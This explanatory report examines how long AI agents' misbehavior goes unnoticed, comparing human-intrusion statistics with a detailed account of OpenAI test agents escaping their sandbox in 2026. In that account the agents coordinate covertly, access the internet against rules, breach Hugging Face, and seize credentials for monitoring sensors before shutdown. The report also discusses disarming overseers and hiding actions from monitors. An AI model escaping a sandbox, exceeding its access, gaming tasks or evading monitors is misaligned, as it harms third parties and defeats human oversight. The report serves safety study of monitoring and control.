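# Detection latency between AI misbehavior and human awareness

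## What detection delay consists of, and why deterrence depends on it

Detection latency is the time between an AI agent's first harmful act and the moment a responsible person knows that the act happened and what it was. An AI agent here means an AI model that acts through tools (running code, sending requests, editing files) over many steps. Suppose a software company assigns an agent to tidy its test servers. On Monday the agent copies administrator credentials it has no permission to access. On Wednesday an automatic alert reports an unusual login. On Friday an engineer opens the alert, reads the logs behind it and understands what happened. The detection latency is four days, even though the company's logs contained the evidence from Monday on.

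The copying is misbehavior, which in this report means harmful or unauthorized action by an AI agent that the people responsible for it did not intend, whatever the agent's motive. Salib and Goldstein (2026), who propose legal rights for AI systems as a safety measure, also use the word for conduct that designers and users did not intend, but they attribute it to goals that differ from human ones. This report's definition also includes simple mistakes.

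| Stage | What has happened by then | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | The agent has done something harmful or unauthorized | Monday: the agent copies the credentials |
| First trace | A record of the act exists, whether or not anyone reads it | Monday, seconds later: the server logs the access |
| Alert | An automatic signal has gone out that something may be wrong | Wednesday: the login warning |
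| Recognition | A responsible person understands what the alert or trace means | Friday morning: the engineer reads the logs |
| Attribution | Investigators know which system or actor caused the harm | Friday evening: the logs lead to the agent |
| Decision | Someone with authority has chosen a response | Saturday: the head of security orders a shutdown |
| Containment | The activity has stopped and the access it gained is gone | Sunday: staff have replaced every copied credential |

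Real cases do not always follow this order. Sometimes no alert fires, and a customer reports the problem instead. Staff can cancel a stolen password before they know who used it, so containment may precede attribution. When the victim and the developer are different companies, as they were when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, the victim may recognize an intrusion while the developer holds the records that would show who was responsible.

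The trace can even come before the act, though a company cannot count on that. Many models produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an action or answer, and a monitor (a program, often itself an AI model, that flags what looks harmful in an agent's actions or reasoning) can read it. An agent that writes out a plan to trick a user into granting full control of a computer reveals the plan before acting on it. For this to work reliably, according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the model must write out any reasoning that a harmful action requires, in a form the monitor can read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks this requirement into five linked conditions, any of which can fail. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found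 that monitoring can fail on hard prediction tasks even when the model cannot reach its answer without written reasoning, a case that had seemed safe.

### Where published detection times stop

Security firms have measured these delays for human intruders for years, but their figures aren't directly comparable because they measure to different endpoints. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present before the victim detects it (Reed, 2023). The median for 2025 was 14 days, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's definition of dwell time also includes the time defenders take to remove the intruder. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which draws on interviews at 600 breached organizations, gives averages of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. Treating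 the combined 241 days as detection time overstates it by a third. The 2026 edition's figures are 183 and 64 days, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

In the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breach reports, "time to containment" starts at the initial compromise and therefore includes the time to discovery, whereas IBM's starts only once the organization has identified the breach. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, examined the database's 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software and found an exact discovery time for only 150. The mean was 198 days, but about 72 percent of the 150 fell below it and a third were discovered within 60 days, so a minority of very slow discoveries raises the average. This skew is one reason Mandiant's median and IBM's mean can differ so much, in addition to their different clients.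 The recorded start dates are also unreliable. One entry shows a discovery time of six years, and Farhang and Grossklags suspect that its "incident date" is really the date of discovery.

None of these definitions separates an alert from a person's understanding of it. In the invented example, the time between the two makes up half of the latency.

### Deterrence and disarmament

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening consequences. It works if the other side expects the threatener to carry out the threat and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), concludes that the risks and possible losses of acting outweigh the gains. Carrying out the threat may also hurt the threatener. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of pedestrians who walk against the lights and deter trucks by stepping in front of them, which depends on the driver believing they will keep walking.

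Detection is only one part of that expectation. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the case of a state that cheats on a treaty and accepts the risk of being found out because it does not expect the consequences to outweigh its gains. In an article a year later, he wrote that detecting violations "is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Detection is still necessary, because nobody can punish a violation they have not noticed.

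The obvious threat against an AI is to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein observe that humans will rationally want to shut down and replace AIs that pursue unwanted goals, and that a shut-down AI cannot achieve any goal. The threat therefore has some force against almost any AI with aims of its own, whether or not it feels fear. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, infers an AI's preferences from its observable behavior and counts any loss to a misaligned AI as a sanction, including the loss of customers.

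Mohseni's bargaining model shows how much can depend on such sanctions. Suppose an AI gives no weight to human welfare and no longer needs anything humans supply. Let *x* be the share of all resources humans must receive to be as well off as they were before AI, and let γ be the loss humans can inflict if bargaining breaks down, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources. A bargain can leave humans better off than before AI and still be better for the AI than conflict only if *x* is smaller than γ. For example, if humans need a fifth of all resources, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output. Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks as AI grows more capable, because the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of a larger total. Late detection would also shrink γ, because a shutdown order does little damage to an AI that has already copied itself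 to machines the order does not reach.

Disarmament occurs when an AI disables humans' ability to carry out a threat against it. It resembles a nuclear first strike that destroys an opponent's arsenal before the opponent can retaliate. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that weapon counts are a poor measure of deterrence, because to deter an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it." Another writer had claimed that ten bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough against any aggressor. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood in hardened shelters at ten separate places, the chance of one surviving a heavy missile attack would be about one in a million. Survival was one of six hurdles he listed, and another was making and communicating the decision to retaliate.

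The tools humans have for responding to an AI agent are more mundane: administrator accounts, access to the machines, trustworthy logs, and a way for the people who must agree on a shutdown to reach one another. Human criminals already attack assets of this kind. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that in 2025 attacked their victims' backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual machines, so that the victims had to either pay or rebuild. The victims knew they were under attack, but they had lost the easy way to respond.

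### The timing condition

Computer security has had a simple rule for such races since the late 1990s. The security writer Schwartau states it as P > D + R, meaning that a system is secure if its protection (P) holds for longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) take together. In his example, an intrusion detector takes 10 seconds to detect an intruder, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person takes five minutes to get to the problem, and fixing it takes two more. The intruder therefore has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and detection accounts for less than 2 percent of that time.

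Farhang and Grossklags give a starker case. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the aircraft and told ground control. This made the hijacking very easy to detect, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m.

Applied to an AI agent and the people who oversee it, with both sides counted from the first harmful act, the condition becomes:

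*time to detect + time to recognize + time to decide + time to contain < time to disarm*

Time to detect runs until the alert, or until someone looks at the trace if there is no alert. Detection latency is the sum of the first two terms. Time to decide includes whatever attribution the response requires, which may be very little for cancelling a password and a lot for retiring a model. In the invented example, the left side is six days, from Monday to Sunday. If the agent could have locked the administrators out by Thursday, the alert on Wednesday would not have prevented it.

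An agent's slowness helps its overseers only where someone is monitoring it. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on protecting buildings, counts an intruder's delay from the first point of detection, so a wall outside the sensors' range gives the guards no extra time to respond. Likewise, an agent that spends three weeks preparing gives its overseers three weeks to respond only if the preparation leaves traces that somebody reads.

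In practice none of these times is fixed, and deterrence depends on what the AI predicts about them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for rival nuclear states that makes the effect visible. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the other side, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the outlay for trying. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

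*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Leaving aside the outlay, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth nine times the damage. At 90 percent, the prize need only be worth a ninth of the damage. The paper does not apply this formula to AI, but if an AI takes the attacker's place, π, the chance of success, becomes the probability that the timing condition fails. Slower detection raises π and so weakens deterrence, even if the threatened punishment is just as severe.

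Detection delay also changes what the overseers should do. In a game from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans either trust an AI or shut it down pre-emptively, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI does at least as well by fighting, trust is not stable, because the humans' best reply is to shut it down first. People who expect to notice misbehavior too late therefore have a reason to act on suspicion alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the resulting security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates a shutdown. It also reports that experts disagree on whether people would detect misaligned AI before it was in control.

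### Harm that accumulates and the single decisive act

The value of a late discovery depends on the kind of harm. An agent that leaks customer records or writes faulty code does a little more damage each day, so stopping it late still prevents further damage. IBM's figures on data breaches are consistent with this. In the 2025 report, breaches that took under 200 days to identify and contain cost $3.87 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.01 million. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the 2026 figures as $4.32 million and $5.65 million. In both years the slow cases cost about 30 percent more. Some of that gap may exist because complicated breaches are both slow to resolve and expensive, and IBM cautions that its sample doesn't support statistical inference.

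When the harm comes from a single decisive act, faster detection helps only if overseers can respond before the act is complete. Salib and Goldstein's examples of catastrophic harm include releasing a bioweapon and attacking a power grid, neither of which they think current systems can carry out unaided. An agent disarming its overseers belongs in the same class. If that takes the agent three days, cutting the total response time from four days to two lets the overseers respond in time, but cutting it from 200 days to 20 does not. Many plausible cases combine the two patterns. The copied credentials did no damage on Monday, but they made a much worse act possible later, and the overseers had the days in between to prevent it.

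### Accident and concealment

When an agent misreads its instructions, it does nothing to hide the result, so the traces are in the usual places and the delay depends mostly on whether anyone looks. An agent that conceals what it does can delete logs, keep each step below the threshold for an alert, or choose actions that resemble its ordinary work. The delay then depends on how well the agent hides compared with how well people and monitors can detect it, and could lengthen as models improve.

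The closest human comparison is between employees who cause a breach by mistake and those who do so on purpose, since both start with legitimate access. IBM reports that breaches take an average of 162 days to identify when employees cause them by mistake and 194 days when malicious insiders do. On these numbers, concealment adds about a fifth to a delay that is already more than five months when nobody is hiding anything. The true difference is probably larger, because the averages include only breaches that someone has found and so miss the best-hidden cases.

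The distinction also matters for deterrence, because a threat can influence only behavior that responds to expected consequences. An agent that blunders is not weighing a penalty, so noticing the blunder sooner limits the damage but does little else. Quick discovery of blunders is also not good evidence that the same people would quickly find an agent that was hiding.

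## Human intruders and insiders: how long they stay unnoticed

Mandiant's annual statistics on dwell times for human intruders go back to 2011, much further than any comparable record for AI agents. The edition that Kutscher presented in March 2026 covers targeted attacks that the firm investigated during 2025, in more than 500,000 hours of work. AI was a minor factor in these attacks, so the figures describe how long organizations take to notice human intruders. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, attackers used language models for reconnaissance, deceiving employees and writing malware, but the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

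### Who notices an intruder, and when

The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. About two in five intrusions were discovered within a week, but almost 12 percent had lasted more than six months and 6 percent more than a year. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names. The increase came from intrusions lasting between a week and six months, which rose from about 42 to 47 percent of the total, while the share lasting longer than that fell slightly.

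Victims detected 52 percent of the intrusions themselves. An outside organization, such as the police or a security company, warned them in 34 percent of cases. In the remaining 14 percent, the attackers revealed the intrusion, usually with a ransom note. The median dwell time was 9 days when victims found the intruder, 25 days when the warning came from outside, and 7 days when it came from the attacker. Outside warnings come later partly because many of them involve intruders that the victim's own defenses have already missed.

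The full report gives the 25-day figure in its text but 26 days in a chart, and it describes the 25 days as a large increase from 11 days in 2024. But *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports a 2024 median of 26 days when outside organizations gave the warning and 5 days when attackers did. The 11 days probably pools the two. If so, warnings from outside organizations took about as long in 2025 as in 2024, and the apparent increase comes from comparing different groups.

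The long-term change is much larger than these yearly changes. The table gives the median dwell time in days for selected years, from the full report Kutscher presented.

| Year | All intrusions | Found by the victim | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | not given | not given |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
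| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

Better detection probably explains a good part of the fall. In 2011 victims found only 6 percent of intrusions themselves, and the median for those they did find has dropped from 56 days to 9 since 2015. But the series doesn't follow the same organizations or kinds of attack from year to year, so a change in what criminals do can shorten the median even if no defender improves.

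### How ransomware shortens the median

Ransomware groups encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for restoring them, so they have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 2025, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44 percent of ransomware cases, after a median of five days. That delay depends on how long the attackers need to prepare and hardly at all on how closely the victim is watching. The median for all ransomware cases was nine days, and none went unnoticed for more than a year.

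Ransomware cases lowered the 2025 median only slightly, by about two days on a rough interpolation, because they made up just 13 percent of the investigations. Without them, the share of intrusions detected within a week drops from 41.5 to 40.5 percent, and the median is still between 8 and 30 days. Attackers also send ransom notes without encrypting anything, when they steal data and threaten to publish it. An AI agent trying to keep its access would have no reason to send either kind of note, so the better comparison is with intruders who were discovered without one.

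The median time that intruders go unnoticed depends more on which clients a security firm counts than on the type of attack. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares the medians that several firms reported that year. For 2024, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported 7 days and Mandiant reported 11. Sophos, which both investigates breaches and monitors subscribers' networks, reported 4 days for ransomware and 11.5 for other intrusions among organizations that called it in to investigate. Among its monitoring subscribers, the medians were as low as 3 days for ransomware and 1 day for other intrusions.

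In the first group, quiet intrusions took almost three times as long to find as ransomware, but among the subscribers they were found sooner than ransomware. Organizations that pay for monitoring may also have better defenses in general, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Still, the reversal suggests that staying quiet delays detection much less when someone is paid to look for intruders.

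### Intrusions that nobody has found

All of these figures leave out intrusions that remain undiscovered. If investigators find seven intrusions that lasted 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 60 and 120 days, the median is 14 days. But if three more intruders are still inside other networks and will outlast all seven, the true median of the ten is 40 days, halfway between 20 and 60, however long those three stay. With seven such intruders instead of three, the true median would exceed 120 days, and nobody could calculate it from the discovered cases.

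Mandiant's 14-day figure is too low because it leaves out intrusions that were never discovered. Nobody knows what share of intrusions those are, so the figure can't be corrected. Waiting for more data won't fully solve this, because some intruders take what they came for, clean up and leave without the victim ever learning of them.

A second error affects the start of the count, because Mandiant measures from the first evidence of malicious activity, and evidence expires. The clearest example is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an attacker issue commands to a machine). An espionage group linked to China installed it on network appliances that cannot run the security software found on ordinary computers. The group probably captured valid passwords there, then used them to log in to the systems that manage a company's virtual machines. Kutscher notes that the backdoor runs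 in the appliance's memory and routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days in BRICKSTORM cases, but organizations commonly keep logs for 90 days. With 90-day retention, the logs from the first 303 days of an average case had expired by the time someone noticed the intruder, including those that would have shown how the attacker got in. Investigators must date the break-in from whatever other evidence survives, and capable attackers also clear logs and disguise when they changed files. If only recent traces remain, the measured dwell time will be too short.

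The missing logs also make it hard for victims to establish what the intruder did. Some never find out, and have to assume and announce that all the data within reach was stolen.

The 393 days are a mean, so they cannot be compared directly with the 14-day median, and investigators found BRICKSTORM in only about 1 percent of the 2025 cases. The median for espionage in general was 122 days, nearly nine times the overall median. These intruders have the strongest motive to stay hidden, and they do so largely by using legitimate accounts and tools already installed on the victim's machines.

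### SolarWinds: fifteen months inside

Many large organizations manage their networks with Orion, a program made by the Texas software company SolarWinds. According to the company, intruders entered its systems on September 4, 2019, and began testing changes to Orion eight days later. US officials attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In February 2020 the intruders inserted a backdoor into the software, and from late March SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it to customers in routine, digitally signed updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' build system. The company did not learn of the code until half a year later.

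A customer, FireEye, discovered the intrusion. The security company, which owned Mandiant at the time, noticed that someone other than the employee had registered a second phone to approve logins to an employee's account. FireEye announced on December 8, 2020, that intruders had stolen its hacking tools. It traced the break-in to Orion and informed SolarWinds on December 12, 465 days after the first entry and 261 days after the first compromised update.

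The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Department of Justice had seen a sign of the intrusion much earlier. In late May 2020, it noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft, and investigators contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find a flaw in their code. The inquiry lapsed that summer. The first suspicion came about two months after the first compromised update, and recognition came more than eight months after it. The people involved had expert help, but they were looking for a weakness in the program when the problem was code that someone had deliberately added to it.

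### Insiders with legitimate access

Employees who abuse legitimate access resemble an AI agent more closely than outside attackers do. Insiders accounted for 6 percent of the 2025 intrusions for which Mandiant could identify the point of entry, and most of them were North Korean IT workers who used false or stolen identities to get remote jobs. Their median time before detection was 122 days, the same as for espionage, and several went undetected for more than a year.

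Such a worker has passed a hiring process, holds a company account and is supposed to log in every day. Almost everything he does on the network is what his employer expects. The same is true of an AI agent that does its assigned work and occasionally misbehaves. The two detection delays do not start from comparable events, however, because the worker's employment is fraudulent from the first day, while an agent's presence is harmless until it misbehaves.

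Fraud by ordinary employees is a better comparison here, because investigators measure its length from the start of the fraud, not from the day the employee was hired. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members on such cases every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 22 percent lasted more than two years and 5 percent more than five. The median fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 by 2022 and has stayed there.

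Two features of the survey distort this figure in opposite directions. Each member described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which probably makes the typical fraud look longer than it is, because large frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and over $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years. But members could report only completed investigations with an identified culprit, which leaves out all undiscovered frauds. The net effect is unknown. IBM's average of 194 days to identify a breach by a malicious insider is about half as long, but it covers a different kind of offense.

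These employees concealed what they did in 89 percent of cases. They most often forged paper documents, and in 17 percent of cases they deleted or withheld electronic files. The employer's records were therefore often false or incomplete in the places where an auditor would look.

Frauds by ordinary employees went undetected for a median of 8 months, those by managers for 14 months, and those by owners and executives for 23 months. Owners and executives went undetected longest even though they took money more than three times as fast as ordinary employees, probably because senior people can override the checks that would catch a junior colleague. ACFE reports that more than half of all cases occurred because controls were missing or someone overrode them. This suggests that how long an AI agent's misbehavior goes unnoticed depends on its permissions as well as its skill at hiding. An agent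 that can edit its own logs or approve its own requests could, like an executive, get around the checks meant to catch it.

Tips led to the discovery of 43 percent of these frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audits found 15 percent, management reviews 13 percent, and automated monitoring of transactions and data only 3 percent. When automated monitoring did catch a fraud, it took a median of seven months, compared with 12 for tips and 24 when the police informed the employer. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. This comparison may overstate the advantage of active methods, because a fraud that software can recognize may have been easier to find in the first place.

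Frauds were also shorter in organizations with a formal channel for tips, lasting 11 months compared with 17 in organizations without one. It's not obvious who would notice and report an AI agent's misconduct the way a colleague does. An employee may notice a coworker's odd invoices because the two share an office, a supplier or a set of accounts. If agents take over most of a department's work, fewer people will be close enough to notice anything, and the organization would have to rely on other agents to report what they see.

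### What carries over to AI agents

Legitimate access and the ability to blend in are the traits that carry over most directly from human insiders to AI agents. The human record suggests that, without additional monitoring, an agent that hides misbehavior within its normal duties would be more like the espionage and insider cases, which took four months to a year to detect, than the 14-day median. These longer delays are a weak basis for a forecast because they come from organizations that were watching people, but they are a better starting point than a median that includes intruders who announce themselves.

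In the Mandiant data, one step of many attacks became far faster while the time intruders went unnoticed changed little. Many criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and then pass the access to a second group, which may steal data or deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a reduction of about 1,300 times. Over the same three years, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, went from 16 days to 14.

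Kutscher attributes the collapse to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs its partner's tools during the initial infection. The 22 seconds cover only the time until the second group obtains access, and it may wait before using it. Even so, defenders once had a working day to deal with a minor infection before a more dangerous group could exploit it, and now they have almost no time. The dwell-time statistics don't reflect this change.

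Attack speed and detection speed can therefore change independently, and an AI agent could widen the gap further. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes about 121,000 actions in 14 days. A detection delay that gives a human intruder time to explore part of a network might give the agent time to finish its whole task. In the timing condition, the time to disarm can shrink from weeks to minutes while the time to detect stays the same. Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor malware alerts as signs of a coming serious attack and to respond while only one machine is affected. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's first small violation, although people would then have many more alerts to examine.

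AI agents also leave better evidence than people do. A dishonest accountant doesn't write down his reasons before altering an invoice, and he produces many of the documents the auditor later reads. An agent's commands normally pass through software the operator controls, which can store them together with any chain of thought. The agent cannot falsify that record unless it gains control of the logs. This is probably the strongest reason to expect shorter delays than in the human cases.

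But someone still has to examine the record. In seven of the eight world regions in ACFE's survey, between 45 and 56 percent of victims used proactive data monitoring, but automated monitoring first exposed only 3 percent of frauds worldwide. Some of this gap arises because monitoring stops certain frauds while they are still small, and those rarely become an investigator's largest case. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that stored data will lead to quick detection.

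A company can also run many copies of the same AI model at once, which it can't do with a person, and each copy that misbehaves gives someone another chance to notice. If one copy has a 1 percent chance of exposure each day, the expected wait is 100 days. With 50 copies whose chances are independent, the expected wait for the first exposure is about two and a half days. This shorter wait depends heavily on independence, but copies of one model are likely to hide in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all.

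The human evidence gives this concern some support. Frauds by three or more people working together caused almost six times the median loss of frauds by one person, but both kinds lasted a median of 12 months. The SolarWinds backdoor went unrecognized for more than eight months, even though it was on thousands of networks, many of them belonging to organizations with skilled security teams. Once one customer had identified it, though, every other customer knew what to look for. An operator that catches one misbehaving copy of a model could likewise search the records of all the other copies, if it has kept them.

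## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI later published a timeline that times most of the main events to the minute, so the delays are easier to measure than those in most intrusions by humans.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. The agents got out through a shared internal server, running a product called Artifactory, from which they could all install software.

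Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An agent that could not pass in the intended way often had a large budget left to look for another way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available.

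### What people knew, and when

The first signs appeared in training runs. On May 12, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. Two weeks later, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. The table lists what the agents did and what people knew at each point, with times in UTC.

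| Time | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 17:06 | Left the first message for other agents | No reported alert |
| May 26, 18:24 | Reached the internet through the shared server | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26, 20:15 | Took administrator control of the server | No reported alert that day |
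| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | After an alert, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level takeover and shut the server down |
| July 7 | Began new test runs | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and approved the restart |
| July 8, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | No reported alert |
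| July 11, 04:38 | Obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not know |
| July 13 | Lost their access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and cut it off |
| July 16–17 | Kept using the message board | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19, 12:03 | Were taking over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert reported unusual account activity |
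| July 19, 17:37 | Lost their first test runs | Responders began the shutdown |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

The attack on Hugging Face began on July 10, when an agent found 14 working leaked logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential settings, including credentials for the company's production systems. That afternoon the agents ran their first command on one of the company's machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for users, and downloaded four private code repositories.

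Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, less than three days after the first disclosure of data. The attack had already shrunk by then, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an external process ended the runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this drop in activity, the largest, was probably a coincidence.

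The public learned the details slowly. On July 16, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent and dated it only to "earlier this week." OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had given the attack's exact date.

### How long detection took

The length of the delay depends on which act starts the clock.

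| Counted from | Time until the alert of July 19, 12:03 |
|---|---|
| First message between agents (May 12) | 67.8 days |
| First internet access through the server (May 26) | 53.7 days |
| Internet access after the rebuild (July 8) | 11.5 days |
| First break-in on an outside system (July 9) | 10.1 days |
| First data from Hugging Face's production systems (July 11) | 8.3 days |

The longest figure, about 68 days, overstates the delay. The agent that left the first note used a password OpenAI had given it, and asking for a file did no harm. May 26 is a better start for the pattern as a whole, because agents were then reaching the internet against the rules and using other people's leaked Hugging Face logins. However, the logins were used in an unrelated workload, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting their use to the July attack.

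The alert came 8.3 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, but OpenAI did not discover the breach until July 20. OpenAI does not give the hour of discovery, so the detection latency was between 8.8 and 9.8 days. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) puts the latency at a week, which is correct if counted from the end of the attack.

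OpenAI's nine-day delay matched Mandiant's 2025 median for human intrusions that victims detected themselves. But OpenAI had far better evidence than a typical victim, because it controlled the machines the agents ran on and had stored the agents' commands and chains of thought. Hugging Face had neither advantage and still noticed the intrusion about a week earlier.

Even the 8.3-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the monitoring tool never reported the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems that day, some of them running on a different model. Nobody saw a connection until responders searched the files that those and earlier agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Without the July 19 attack on its own systems, OpenAI would have had to learn of the Hugging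 Face attack some other way.

OpenAI probably would have learned of its agents' involvement from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face told them that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face had also already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Each company held half of the evidence, and attribution took less than a day once they shared it. They had not shared this evidence when they were in contact on July 17, because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

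### Between the alert and the shutdown

Responders began to stop the test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents made considerable progress in that time.

At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar items) from the service where OpenAI stored them. These included credentials for sensors belonging to the OpenAI cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 the agents had full control of a machine underlying the shared server. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account, and by 17:00 agents had taken over parts of the test itself. They completed one of the assigned challenges at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

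OpenAI reports no attempt to use the sensor credentials to blind the monitoring tool, and the agents seem to have been interested in the test, so this was not disarmament. But it shows how the timing condition could fail, because the agents obtained credentials for part of the monitoring in less than half the time people needed to start a shutdown. An agent that wanted to prevent the shutdown would have had almost three hours left to try, although a sensor's credentials do not necessarily give control over the sensor.

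The alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also fell on weekends, the second on a national holiday weekend. Weekend timing could contribute to delays because agents keep working at the same pace while their overseers usually work less. However, OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause of delay, and three alerts are too few to establish a pattern.

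Containment also took days after the shutdown began. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that the research model's family was shut down by July 23, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29, ten days after the alert.

### Why the early alerts did not lead to recognition

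People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem three times before the attack. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

A team noticed the message board around May 26, within about two weeks of the first message, and noticed the forbidden internet access at about the time it began. Very little of the 54-day delay was therefore due to a lack of visible evidence. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told or what it made of the behavior. One plausible explanation for the delay is that cheating in training is common, and researchers who see agents take shortcuts every week have little reason to treat another one as an emergency. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models.

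The responders got much further on June 27. After their tool reported a scan of the internal network, they correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but ExploitGym is meant to have agents attack software, so the scan may have looked like a normal part of the test.

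The responders also did not know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before. Nobody discovered this until July 5, nine days later. The discovery was partly luck, because the agents, unlike ransomware groups, did not announce themselves. Their heavy traffic had crashed the server, and responders found the takeover while restoring it.

Responders found a serious problem on July 5. The same day, they took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker on July 6 and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

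OpenAI repaired the server, which was a sensible response to a software vulnerability but did not change the agents' behavior. It then gave the same kind of agents the same impossible tasks. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on July 7, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

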